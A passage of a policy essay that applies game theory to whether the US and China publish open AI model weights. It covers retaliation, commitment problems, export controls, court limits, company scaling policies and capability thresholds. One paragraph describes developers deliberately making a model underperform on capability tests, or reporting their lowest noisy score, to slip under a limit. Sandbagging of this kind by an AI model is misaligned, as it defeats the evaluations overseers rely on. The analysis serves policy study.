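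The gain k can also be negative. A published model may keep helping criminals who attack its own country, and if this lowers the defector's payoff by 1 in every later round, the required weight drops to 0.44. This happens only if later releases don't make the old model redundant. If both states publish stronger models every round, attackers will use those instead.

Models age mainly because somebody publishes better ones, which creates a problem for forgiveness. Suppose a state defects once, then withholds its next model while the rival retaliates for one round, and then both go back to withholding. If the defector's model remains the best one that anyone can download, it keeps its users. With a gain of 1 that never fades, the defector gets 2, then −4, then 0 in every later round, plus 1 in each round after the first. The total is 2.8 at a weight of 0.8 and positive at every weight. One round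 of retaliation therefore doesn't deter a state whose gain lasts. It does deter the state if the rival's own release wins the developers back, because k then falls to zero. But both models stay public, so each defection and the retaliation that follows leave stronger open models available than before.

### Waiting, and the fear of being second

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar decision, whether to build on wild land when nobody knows how valuable the land will turn out to be. A developer can build later but can't restore the land after building on it. They showed that waiting has a value of its own if the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime, even for somebody who doesn't mind risk.

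The same reasoning applies to releasing model weights. Suppose a release would do harm of 1 or 6 with equal probability, and a state that releases alone gains 4 before subtracting the harm. Releasing now has an expected payoff of 0.5, which is better than never releasing. If the state can learn the true harm by waiting one round, it will release only if the harm is 1, which happens half the time and gives a payoff of 3. If it values next round's payoff at 0.9 of the same payoff now, waiting is worth 1.35, or 0.85 more than releasing at once.

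Waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. In Kimi K3's case this happened quickly, because UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber results before Moonshot published the weights. A developer can also learn by hosting a model for a few months and seeing what customers try to do with it. A state that set its model aside without testing it would get the same 0.5 a round later and lose a little by waiting.

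The rival may publish while a state waits. In the payoff table, the waiting state then gets −5.5 on average, compared with −3 if it had released at the same time, so it loses 2.5 by waiting. If the rival also waits, the state gains 0.85 by waiting. It should therefore wait only if it thinks the chance of a rival release is below about 25 percent. Two governments that both want to wait can still both publish if each thinks the other has a 30 percent chance of publishing.

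How patient each state can be depends on how much it loses by coming second. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that states cooperate more readily when they lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others. A state that loses only 0.5 to its rival by withholding alone, instead of 2, can wait until the chance of a rival release reaches 46 percent. The loss may be closer to 0.5, since open models age within months and developers have switched easily between model families.

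### What counts as a defection

With open weights, the violation and the damage happen at the same time, whereas arms inspectors try to find missiles before anyone fires them. Anyone can see the upload within minutes, so the other side knows what happened and can retaliate quickly, but by then people have copied the file. Developers sometimes announce a release in advance, as Moonshot did with K3, and Chinese companies now have to register some exports, which gives Beijing notice but not Washington.

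Responsibility for some releases is unclear. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the web forum 4chan. If the two countries had agreed to withhold weights, a leak like this would look the same as a defection that a government had arranged and could deny, and it would do the same harm.

Distillation is a harder case. A developer distils a stronger model by training its own on that model's answers, which a hosted model provides continuously. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorized distillation that it attributed to several Chinese developers, including Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot. OpenAI linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. VOA reports that Moonshot had told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not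 distillation. Also in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in an advisory on distillation and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

If one of these companies publishes a model that it distilled from a closed American one, Washington can say that China has released American technology, while Beijing can say that a Chinese company has published its own work. Nobody outside the company can easily prove either claim. American officials may feel that they are answering a defection before they have agreed on any rule about weights. For now, American firms have mostly responded with defences, which don't require proof of guilt. Zhou describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing the earlier parts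 of a conversation, which had let them extract the model's reasoning.

A release just under an agreed limit can look like a violation because test scores are imprecise. A model that its developer measured at 58 against a limit of 60 may score 62 in the rival's laboratory. If each state wrongly sees a violation in 5 percent of rounds and answers with permanent release, the agreement has a 36 percent chance of lasting ten rounds. Tit for tat also does badly with errors, because one mistaken retaliation provokes another. The two states then take turns releasing alone, and each averages −1 per round instead of 0.

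Axelrod found that tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, where it finished 24th because other entrants had written programs that exploited its delayed retaliation. A compromise that still allows for errors is to overlook some apparent violations at random. With no lasting gain and a weight of 0.8, a state can leave up to 29 percent of them unanswered without making constant defection profitable. But when the lasting gain k is 1, even certain and permanent retaliation only just deters at that weight, so the state can't overlook any.

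### Punishing with chips, minerals and contracts

A government that answers a release with another release also hurts itself, because the harm from published models crosses borders. It might prefer a different response that it can later reverse. Axelrod and Keohane discussed this kind of response as issue linkage, in which a state punishes behaviour on one issue by acting on another.

In trade, China and the United States regularly retaliate with measures they can later suspend. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, China extended the suspension to January 27,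 2027, a few weeks after the truce expires on January 10. The threat is serious because China makes 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium. Ordinary licensing rules and a ban on sales to the American military stay in force, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China can reimpose the wider ban at any time, so it can keep using it as a threat.

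Washington tested that threat in the same month. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in other countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to large overseas data centres that serve companies headquartered in China. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also face new licensing requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. The next day China's Ministry of Commerce said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). A week later it extended the minerals suspension anyway. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, had argued that Beijing should hold off on reimposing the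 related controls on rare earths because doing so would wreck the truce (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). In this exchange neither side has retaliated immediately against every move, and both still have a truce to preserve.

A linked punishment could in theory make up for the lasting gain. If a defector loses c in every later round through sanctions, in addition to what it loses from the rival's releases, the required weight becomes 2/(3.5 + c − k). With k = 1.5, where retaliation in kind can't work at all, sanctions worth 0.5 a round lower the required weight to 0.8. Sanctions count toward c only if they depend on the release, because a state that would be sanctioned anyway loses nothing more by publishing.

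The November chip rule fails this test. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Moonshot publishes its best models and Alibaba has just kept its newest flagship private, but the rule exposes both companies, and neither can escape it by withholding weights.

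The American action against DeepSeek does not reward restraint either. In an order that became public in October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the grounds were that the company stores data in China, collects users' personal details and may have security holes in its software. Most of these dangers come from DeepSeek's own app and servers. An agency that ran the weights on its own machines would not be sending prompts to China, but the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The order therefore reduces the adoption gain from open weights, but their publication is not among its stated grounds.

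The department also didn't publish the order until October 20. It had issued the order on July 24, according to most accounts, or on June 26, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. DeepSeek can't have changed its behaviour over the summer in response to a penalty it hadn't heard about. CyberScoop also points out that the order names no other Chinese developer, although officials have made similar accusations against Moonshot and Alibaba, so a rival would learn very little from it about which conduct brings punishment.

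The commercial effect is also small. Private businesses and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Microsoft had already put DeepSeek-R1 on its cloud, and Amazon's cloud made Z.ai's GLM-5.3 generally available in October, according to Global Times (2026), which cited Z.ai. Within two days of the order's publication, DeepSeek had registered with Beijing to keep releasing its models openly.

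Chip controls reduce what Chinese firms can publish. Reuters reported in late November that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due that month, was running late, and one of its sources said the new rule could push it into 2027. Kyle Chan told VOA that limits on rented computing power would have a major effect on the large training runs behind flagship models, and that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term. A weaker or later model does less harm when it comes out. But the controls don't change the choice between publishing a finished model and keeping it private, and they don't seem to have done so in practice. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* observes that Chinese firms kept releasing better models throughout the years of chip restrictions, and Webster also found in August 2026 that the open releases had continued.

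The controls may encourage publication. A company short of chips can't serve many customers itself, so it has more reason to let others run its model, as Moonshot did in July. If the shortage makes publication worth 0.5 more than hosting, whatever the rival does, the required weight in the original example rises from 0.57 to 0.71. Exclusion from foreign government contracts has the same effect, since a company with fewer hosted sales has less to lose by giving its model away. Over a longer period, the controls also give Chinese firms a reason to move to Huawei's chips, after which Washington would have less to threaten them with. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

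When Chinese firms did hold back in late 2026, they seem to have been responding to Beijing. Ding and Anderson connect the recent cuts to Chinese models' hacking abilities with the government's draft export ban, which covers AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3 for security and warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August, two months before the draft. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5 whom they quote, thinks Beijing increasingly sees strong cyber abilities as strategic assets. If Beijing withholds a model to keep such an asset for itself, it isn't reciprocating American restraint, and it may not hold back a model it considers less valuable, even if the United States fears that model.

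The Commerce Department could still use the chip rule as a conditional punishment. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers must get a licence by February 17, 2027, to continue, and the department will decide case by case. It could grant a licence on the condition that the customer withholds the weights of models with dangerous abilities, and revoke it after a release, though nothing in the published terms suggests that it plans to.

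## Whether each government can make a believable promise

Retaliation comes only after somebody has published a model, and by then the harm is done. Each government would rather know beforehand that the other will hold back. Either could promise this, so the other has to judge what the government making the promise would lose by breaking it.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to bargaining theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He used "commitment" to mean a step that makes it damaging or impossible to go back on a promise or threat. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy expects it to fight. Schelling's most useful example here is the legal right to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that couldn't be sued would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have no reason to trust its promise to repay.

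A government can make a release irreversible by letting a firm upload a model's weights. It has no equally simple way to guarantee that the weights stay unpublished, because the developer still has the file and can publish it later. Even a developer that deleted the file could train the model again.

### Tying hands and paying in advance

In a 1997 article on how governments signal their intentions, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of making a promise believable. Leaders can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for instance by promising in public, where voters will punish them for backing down. Or they can sink costs by spending money now that they won't get back whatever they do later.

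A government could tie its hands on open weights with a law that heavily fines developers for publishing them, or with a treaty that would reduce its trade if it broke the terms. It could sink costs by paying its firms to keep a model private. A company sinks a cost when it removes hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, since restoring the lost ability would take more training.

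The two methods work differently in the release game. In the prisoner's dilemma example, where a release does harm of 2, a state might arrange to lose an extra amount if its firms publish. These amounts, like the other payoffs, are invented.

| Penalty for releasing | Best reply if the rival withholds | Best reply if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | release (1 against 0) | release (−2.5 against −4) |
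| 2.25 | withhold (0 against −0.25) | release (−3.75 against −4) |
| 3 | withhold (0 against −1) | withhold (−4 against −4.5) |

A penalty of 1 is too small to change anything. A penalty of 3 would make the state keep its promise even after its rival had released, and a rival without a penalty of its own would then release and receive a payoff of 2. Only a penalty between 2 and 2.5 makes the state hold back if its rival does and release if its rival releases. In general the penalty has to lie between g − h and s + l − e, and no government could set a fine or a political embarrassment that precisely. A government can avoid this problem by making a promise that lapses if the rival releases, because any penalty above 2 then works.

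Sunk costs don't change what a state wants to do afterwards, so they don't help if everyone already knows that the harm is 2. They help when each side is unsure how much harm the other expects. Suppose a state that puts the harm at 6 wants to convince a rival with the same fears. If it succeeds, both withhold and it gets 0 instead of −5.5, a gain of 5.5. A state that puts the harm at only 2 could pretend to be worried, wait for the rival to withhold and then release alone, getting 2 instead of −1.5, a gain of 3.5. A sunk cost between 3.5 and 5.5 is therefore convincing, because only the worried state would accept it. But 3.5 is nearly as much as the adoption gain of 4, whereas a state that ties its hands and keeps its promise loses nothing by doing so. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war in his model.

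### What American law allows

The political scientist Robert Putnam pointed out in 1988 that a government can break an international promise unwillingly, because its legislature, courts or voters won't let it keep the promise. He called this involuntary defection. It is a serious risk for an American promise to restrict the release of model weights, since any company or researcher barred from publishing could sue.

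The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to block a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

Computer code has some of the same protection. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, who had wanted to publish an encryption program, and found that the export licensing rules for such programs unlawfully restrained speech. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they ruled. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is protected speech. But in 2001 a third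 upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

These cases concerned programs that people had written, and the courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. Researchers do publish weights to share their results with other scientists. But nobody can read trillions of numbers as an argument, and the government would want to stop people from running the models. If judges followed the DVD case, a ban would have to serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban on models that had demonstrated dangerous hacking skills would be more likely to survive than a ban on all large models.

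A ban would also be harder to defend if a comparable Chinese model were already public, because judges would ask what the ban achieved. The hydrogen bomb case ended largely because similar information had been published elsewhere. Whether the US government can uphold its promise in court may therefore depend partly on whether China is keeping its own.

American export controls generally don't apply to published technology, meaning technology that anyone can get without restriction. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights on the grounds that the benefits of open models currently outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The Trump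 administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, as ChinaTalk notes. A separate law, which gives the president emergency economic powers, forbids using those powers to block exports of "informational materials". Courts relied on that exception in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

The exception for published technology is a regulation, however, and the Commerce Department has narrowed it before. Since 2020 the department has required a licence to post online certain files that a machine can use to make a gun. It could write a similar rule for the weights of dangerous models, and the companies could then sue.

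The US government has shown that it can act quickly against a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over their cyber risk, and both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *Model Panic*, an essay from R Street, a think tank that favours open models. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled. An order against an open-weight model has to come before the weights are uploaded, and the administration has excluded such models from the voluntary reviews that might have given it notice.

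R Street thinks the order did more harm than good. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the order, and its founder publicly regretted the sudden loss of some frontier models. R Street's essay argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi won't depend on a technology that officials can switch off. If that is right, the order reduced adoption of American models and so counts as a sunk cost, which might persuade Beijing that Washington takes the danger from hacking seriously. Chinese officials were following events, since a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's city government, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed the order's withdrawal on July 6. But the signal was weak, because the department lifted the order in under three weeks and had acted against a hosted model, not against publication.

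The Diffusion Rule lasted four months and the Anthropic order 18 days, which is another reason for doubt. A statute would be harder to undo, but Congress would have to pass it, and the president could veto it. A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. A president can make an agreement alone, but the next president can withdraw from it, as Trump did in 2018 from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

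These risks compound. In the example where the model does harm of 6, a state does better to withhold only if it is at least 56 percent sure that its rival will too. If Beijing thought an American ban had a 70 percent chance of surviving in court and then a 75 percent chance of surviving the next election, it would be only 52.5 percent sure that the ban would last. It would therefore do better to release, even though it thought the ban would probably survive each test.

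### Beijing's power to refuse

The Chinese government faces no comparable challenge in court. In December 2025, Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. The Chinese government stopped the sale, and ChinaTalk describes how a Commerce Ministry review and then a security review led to the deal's reversal.

Webster's July article in Transpacifica, *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, examined the Reuters report on the Commerce Ministry's meetings with developers. Two of Reuters' three sources said the limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models. Two sources also said that the scope was undecided and that the limits might apply only to future models. Webster suggested watching for two signs of government pressure: laboratories that stop publishing their best models, and open models released with limits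 required by the government.

The evidence since then is mixed. Alibaba held back the weights of its newest flagship in the autumn, but it had already kept its best model private in the spring, before the reported meetings. Moonshot and Tencent cut the hacking abilities of the models they released in the autumn, which resembles the second sign, although no published order required it.

Webster also thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for Beijing to stop a release than the commonly suggested danger that open models could help dissidents organize. He doubts the latter because anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US–China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026), likewise thought in July that China might come to find such models too dangerous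 to release.

The export proposal of October 16 supports their view that hacking would be the trigger. It would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17 others. One of the bans covers AI tools that write and disguise malicious code for attacks on sensitive systems. Exporting the weights of a large model would require a licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on one of several measures. ChinaTalk found that by October 20 no released Chinese model had reached the training limit, but four, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter limit.

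The proposal is less strict than it sounds because it makes an important exception for open release. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a ministry spokesperson explains that developers who open-source AI technology would get automatic licences, so they could export it almost as soon as they reported it. The table shows how each part of the scheme would affect a firm that wanted to publish weights.

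| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a firm that wants to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before export | in force since October 16 | must file first |
| Licence for the weights of leading models | proposed | gets the licence automatically |
| Ban on exporting malicious-code tools | proposed | can't publish them |
| Exclusion of technology already public | proposed | needs no licence for weights already released |

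Under the draft, Beijing would let its firms publish a model like Kimi K3 after some paperwork. It would forbid tools built for malicious code, but tools that help to find security flaws would only need a licence, and the ministry's explanation of automatic licences makes no exception for them. The draft would do little to reassure an American official who worried mainly about models that find such flaws. As the last row shows, the rules would not cover anything published before they take effect, which gives firms a reason to hurry, as ChinaTalk points out.

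The Commerce Ministry closed its public consultation on November 15. Two days later, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned clients in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the registration duty already applied to them, including when they license weights to users abroad, but that they could not yet count on the promised exceptions. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American firm Akin, adds that it was still unsettled which technologies and activities the duty covered. The ministry had issued export controls on drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers in the same week as the AI proposal, and those took effect on November 18. As of early December it had not adopted a final rule on AI models, so the registration duty was the only new obligation on developers.

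China's main economic planning agency announced in early November that it was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, according to Ding and Anderson. China issues most of its national standards as recommendations, so the national standards body's draft rules on open models may not be binding, though regulators can refer to such standards in binding rules.

Chinese firms must register exports, so an official who sees a worrying filing can telephone the company. The ministry can also tighten the licensing terms later without asking a legislature. This freedom makes Beijing's promises hard to believe, because the government can loosen its rules just as easily, and nobody can sue it for granting a licence that it had promised another state to refuse.

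The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast described the effect of such freedom in a 1989 article on English government finance. Before 1688 the Crown could default on its debts at will, so lenders were wary. After Parliament gained control of taxes and spending, the government could borrow more because it was less able to break its promises. Its debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, much of it borrowed for war with France.

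China could make a binding commitment by agreeing to let foreign testers examine strong models before release, or by accepting trade penalties for a breach. It could also promise a licensing rule in a treaty, though the other side would have to monitor whether officials applied it. So far its public promises favour release. Xi has urged other countries to embrace open source, and the ministry has offered easier technology exports to members of the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. If refusing a release would embarrass Beijing in front of those countries and lower its payoff by 1, the penalty needed to keep it from publishing in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 2 to 3.

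### Company promises with a way out

Companies have tried promising restraint on their own, with discouraging results. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development of stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. It removed that promise in February 2026. Under the revised policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer.

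Anthropic faced a penalty for dropping its old promise, since customers, employees and journalists could criticise it. They did, and the company dropped the promise anyway, presumably because it expected a pause to do it more harm than the criticism. No rival had promised to pause in return, so Anthropic would have paused alone while its competitors trained the same kind of model.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in 2024, which the company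 justified on the grounds that it would add little risk itself in that situation.

A clause like this makes a state safer from exploitation, because its promise lapses when the rival publishes. It also makes the promise easier to believe, because nobody expects a state to accept −4 in the penalty table when it could have −1.5. But deciding when the clause applies is difficult. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and the rival may disagree. If two companies each have such a clause and each thinks the other's safeguards are slightly worse, both can relax their rules without either believing that it went first.

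A company that wrongly relaxes the safeguards on a hosted model can restore them the next day. If it used an escape clause to publish the model's weights, it could not withdraw them. Any escape clause in an agreement on weights would therefore need a stricter test than OpenAI's, and someone other than the releasing side would have to apply it.

Promises are more believable when they match a company's interest. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from hosted access, so a promise to keep their best weights private is easy to believe, even without a policy document. Anthropic offers one model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations for defensive work. But neither company can make promises for Meta or Nvidia, which want more open American models.

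### What the summits have produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda at the last two meetings. After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

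In a speech on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" (Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

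Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither side put this in writing, according to VOA. The Chinese state news agency gave a broader account: Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

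On the same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He added that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. In Fearon's terms, a leader who says this publicly ties his hands against a treaty, since signing one would then look like a retreat. Some American politicians do want restrictions on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, and her party has just made large gains in the midterm elections.

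None of the reported terms from September or November mentions model weights, and neither government has reported promising to withhold a model. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. George Chen, a consultant who attended the business events in Shenzhen, said the two sides might prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, which would also build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

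The exchange on testing could matter most for weights, because the two governments can't agree to hold back dangerous models until they agree on which models are dangerous. It could also bring their estimates of the harm closer together, which matters because in the release game one state with a low estimate is enough to make both release. But a government could share its testing methods while keeping its worst findings secret.

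The incident channel is less useful because officials would presumably use it after something had gone wrong. A call can lead a developer to switch off a hosted model that is running out of control, but if the trouble comes from weights that anyone can download, the caller can only warn the other side to prepare. The channel could be more useful if the two governments also used it before a release. Beijing already learns about some releases through registration and could pass on the dates, but the announced terms don't require it to.

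## Capability thresholds, participation conditions and delayed release

The two governments may soon compare how they test advanced models, but test results have no effect without a rule that sets the consequences. A rule on open weights must specify which models stay private and for how long. Suppose a firm has trained a model that scores 70 on an agreed measure of hacking ability, while the best public model scores 62. The table shows how four kinds of rule would affect that firm, using invented scores and limits.

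| Rule | Example | What happens to the model at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability threshold | no weights above a score of 60 | stays private |
| Relative threshold | no weights more than 5 points above the best public model | stays private until a public model reaches 65 |
| Participation threshold | a limit applies only once named states have accepted it | depends on who has joined |
| Delay | weights may come out 90 days after selected defenders get the model | becomes public in 90 days |

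Whether each rule works depends on who gains by breaking it, who can see the breach, and what happens when a developer outside the two countries publishes a stronger model.

### A fixed capability threshold

A fixed threshold needs a measurement that both sides accept. For hacking, testers could count how often a model takes over a simulated company network, as AISI does. They would have to remove the model's refusals, since any capable user could do the same, and set a budget, because a model that fails on a small budget may succeed when it can try for longer.

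The choice of budget can decide whether a model falls below a capability threshold. Commey cites AISI's estimate that one long attempt on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore buy 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the attacker would have a 97 percent chance of getting in at least once. A rule that allowed any model with a success rate below 10 percent per attempt would allow this one.

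Tests also become less informative as models improve. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it compared the larger model with its best closed one on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting skills that could help someone make a biological weapon. The open model scored 1.2 percentage points lower, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek and Moonshot models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. When scores are this close, a small measurement error can put any of these models on either side of a limit. Similarly, two generations of GPT-6 beat AISI's hardened network in every completed run, so the results can't show which is more dangerous. Testers can build harder tests, but each new test reopens the argument about where to set the limit.

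A developer that wants to publish can also make its model look weaker than it is. It could train the model to fail on questions that resemble the test, and a little further training after release might bring the ability back. Or it could repeat a noisy test and report the lowest score. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, a model whose true level is 62 will typically score about 59 on the lowest of ten runs, just under a limit of 60.

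Even when testing is honest, a score measures the model only as it was on the day of the test. Jin and colleagues found that the best models adapted from an open release often beat the original, and better software tools can raise a model's performance without further training. If later fine-tuning usually adds 5 points, a model should score at most 55 at publication to stay within a limit of 60. Nobody knows how much users will add over two years, so this margin is a guess.

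Developers also tend to release models right at a limit. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a regulator that gives legal exemptions to models above a certain level of openness. In the model, the developer's best choice is always fully closed, fully open, one of two intermediate levels, or exactly the regulator's threshold. A limit on capability would probably have a similar effect. A firm whose model scored 66 could remove some of its hacking skill and publish it at 59, under the limit. The rule would then achieve little if users could restore the lost skill.

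A state gains by breaking a fixed limit whenever the adoption gain exceeds the harm to itself (g > h), and its firms have more reason to push for a breach because they bear less of the harm. Anyone can test the weights after publication, so a large breach is obvious, but a breach of two or three points could be measurement error. If a firm in a third country publishes a model at 70, the limit stays at 60. Both states then lose users to that firm, and attackers have the stronger model anyway. Governments would want an exit clause for this case, but it would make the limit depend on what others have published, and so partly a relative threshold.

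Commey calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule. Two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can put one to use much faster.

### A danger line nobody can locate

A limit of 60 would be a political choice, and the governments would be guessing at the actual level at which public models start to cause much more harm. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on how people cooperate under this kind of uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg designed it with climate tipping points in mind but did not tell the participants so.

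Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played for money in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

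Ten groups played this version. Thirty more played versions in which the size of the loss, the number of chips needed, or both were unknown until a computerised wheel picked them at the end.

| Loss | Chips needed | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 150 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| €15 | 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

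Uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference, while uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation. When everyone knew that 150 chips were needed, a fair share was 15 chips and cost €6. A student who expected the others to buy their shares would save €6 by buying nothing but lose more than €15. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 cut the risk of the loss by only one percentage point. Such a chip was worth €0.20 to its buyer, including the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip cost €1. It was worth €2 to the whole group, so the game had become a prisoner's dilemma.

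Communication didn't prevent failure among groups that faced an unknown threshold. On average, students in these groups proposed higher targets than students in the other groups (166 chips against 152) and pledged slightly more, but 82 percent of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 percent bought at least as many as they had pledged, and two groups failed, each because one member bought far fewer chips than pledged.

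Barrett had set out the theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writing that if avoiding a known threshold costs little compared with the catastrophe, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

The same reasoning applies to releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 4 from each release, that each release raises the best public score by 5 points, and that a harm of 6 follows once a public model passes the danger line. If everybody knows that the line is at 60, the state won't publish a model at 65. Now suppose that the line is equally likely to lie anywhere between 60 and 80. A model at 65 has a 25 percent chance of crossing it, so the expected harm is 1.5 and the state publishes. If no harm follows, the line must lie between 65 and 80, and the next release has an expected harm of 2. If that release is also harmless, the one after it has an expected harm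 of 3. Only at the step from 75 to 80 does the expected harm, now 6, exceed the gain, and the chance of crossing the line before that step is 75 percent.

Better testing could change this result. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a follow-up experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg predicted how much uncertainty would prevent cooperation, and found that behaviour changed sharply around that point. With the payoffs of the first experiment, cooperation should hold if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In the release example, the state would keep the model at 65 private if testers could narrow the range for the danger line to less than 7.5 points.

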